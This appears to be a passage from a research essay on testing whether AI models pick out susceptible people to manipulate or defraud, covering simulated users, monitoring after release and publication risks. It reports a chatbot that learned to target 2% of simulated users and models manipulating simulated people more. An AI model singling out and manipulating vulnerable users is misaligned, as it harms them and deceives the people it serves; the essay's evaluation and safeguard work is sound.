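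Researchers need to weight results from known victims as they would any other oversample. If 3% of adults have sent money to a mail fraud, an effect measured among such people gets a weight of 3% in the population average. Researchers must also protect the list of participants, because it would help a fraudster find likely victims.

### When are simulated people a valid substitute?

Using simulated people avoids these ethical problems. Researchers can also create thousands of highly susceptible ones and repeat the same conversation with each as often as they like, so the forecasting method of Jones, Tong and colleagues could work on them.

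Simulated users are a limited test because the researchers decide how much the users differ and which signs reveal the susceptible ones. Williams and colleagues, whose chatbot learned to target 2% of its simulated users, say that their simulated feedback doesn't represent real users in every setting but is plausible for some minorities of users. Their experiment therefore couldn't establish how many real users are susceptible or how easy they are to recognise.

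Models also behave differently with simulated people. Akbulut and colleagues observed more manipulation in those conversations. A test on simulated people could therefore misrepresent both how the model behaves and how people respond.

Researchers could check a simulation by giving the same harmless requests to real people and to simulated versions of them. For target selection, the simulation should match the AUC and targeting curve for real people as well as their average compliance rate. If 10% of both groups complied but the model could identify the simulated compliers much more easily, the simulation would exaggerate the value of screening. Even if all three measures matched, applying the simulation to ruinous requests would be an extrapolation.

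Simulated people are most useful for finding out what an AI agent tries to do. To test whether an agent looks for susceptible people at all, researchers could give it a persuasive goal and a list of simulated people, some described as easily led, and see whom it contacts.

### Monitoring after release

A developer with millions of users will encounter people that no test included. Besides counting harmful conversations, it can look for target selection by comparing how its model treats different users who ask for similar things. Grouping conversations by what users had revealed about themselves could reveal a pattern that doesn't show up in the overall harm rate.

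This kind of monitoring works better when the AI itself selects the targets than when a fraudster does, because a fraudster may choose them elsewhere and the developer would see only the resulting conversations. In those cases, developers would need information from banks and police about who lost money. Monitoring also involves reading sensitive conversations, so developers should limit who can see them and how long they are kept.

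### Is it too speculative?

Target selection doesn't have to be done by the AI. Fraudsters have already bought lists of likely targets from marketing companies, and a more persuasive AI would be useful to anyone who has such a list. Testing for target selection is therefore not premature, even though there is little evidence that AI systems can pick out susceptible people in real life.

Asking participants about themselves before the conversation would cost very little. Akbulut and colleagues asked about AI literacy and trust in AI only afterward, when the conversation could have affected the answers. Asking beforehand would have let them draw a targeting curve from the same 10,101 people. A sample of that size is big enough to detect a large difference in the top 10%, but not in a one-in-1,000 minority. If several such curves were flat for scores based on realistic information, there would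 be good reason not to pay for larger studies.

### Would it stigmatise people or help criminals?

Studying who is susceptible could encourage people to treat whole groups as gullible. Evaluators can mostly avoid this by reporting a targeting curve and an AUC, which show how well a ranking works without revealing the traits behind it. Naming those traits would often be misleading anyway, because even among the highest-scoring households in the study by Xu and colleagues, about nine in ten would not have lost money.

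Researchers sometimes have good reason to name a group, for example so that a bank can protect its members better. They should then report how much people within the group vary and how many of them did not comply.

A more serious worry is that the research could help fraudsters, who could use a working screening score or the instructions that got a model to produce it. Evaluators can publish the curve, the AUC and the sample size while keeping the score private or deleting it. Other researchers then couldn't fully check the result, so an independent evaluator or a government institute would need access under strict conditions.

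Even if an evaluator publishes only the AUC, fraudsters would learn from a high figure that a model is worth trying. This would help newcomers more than established fraudsters, who already have payment records. If a model scored well above existing methods, the evaluator should tell the developer and allow time to add safeguards before publishing.
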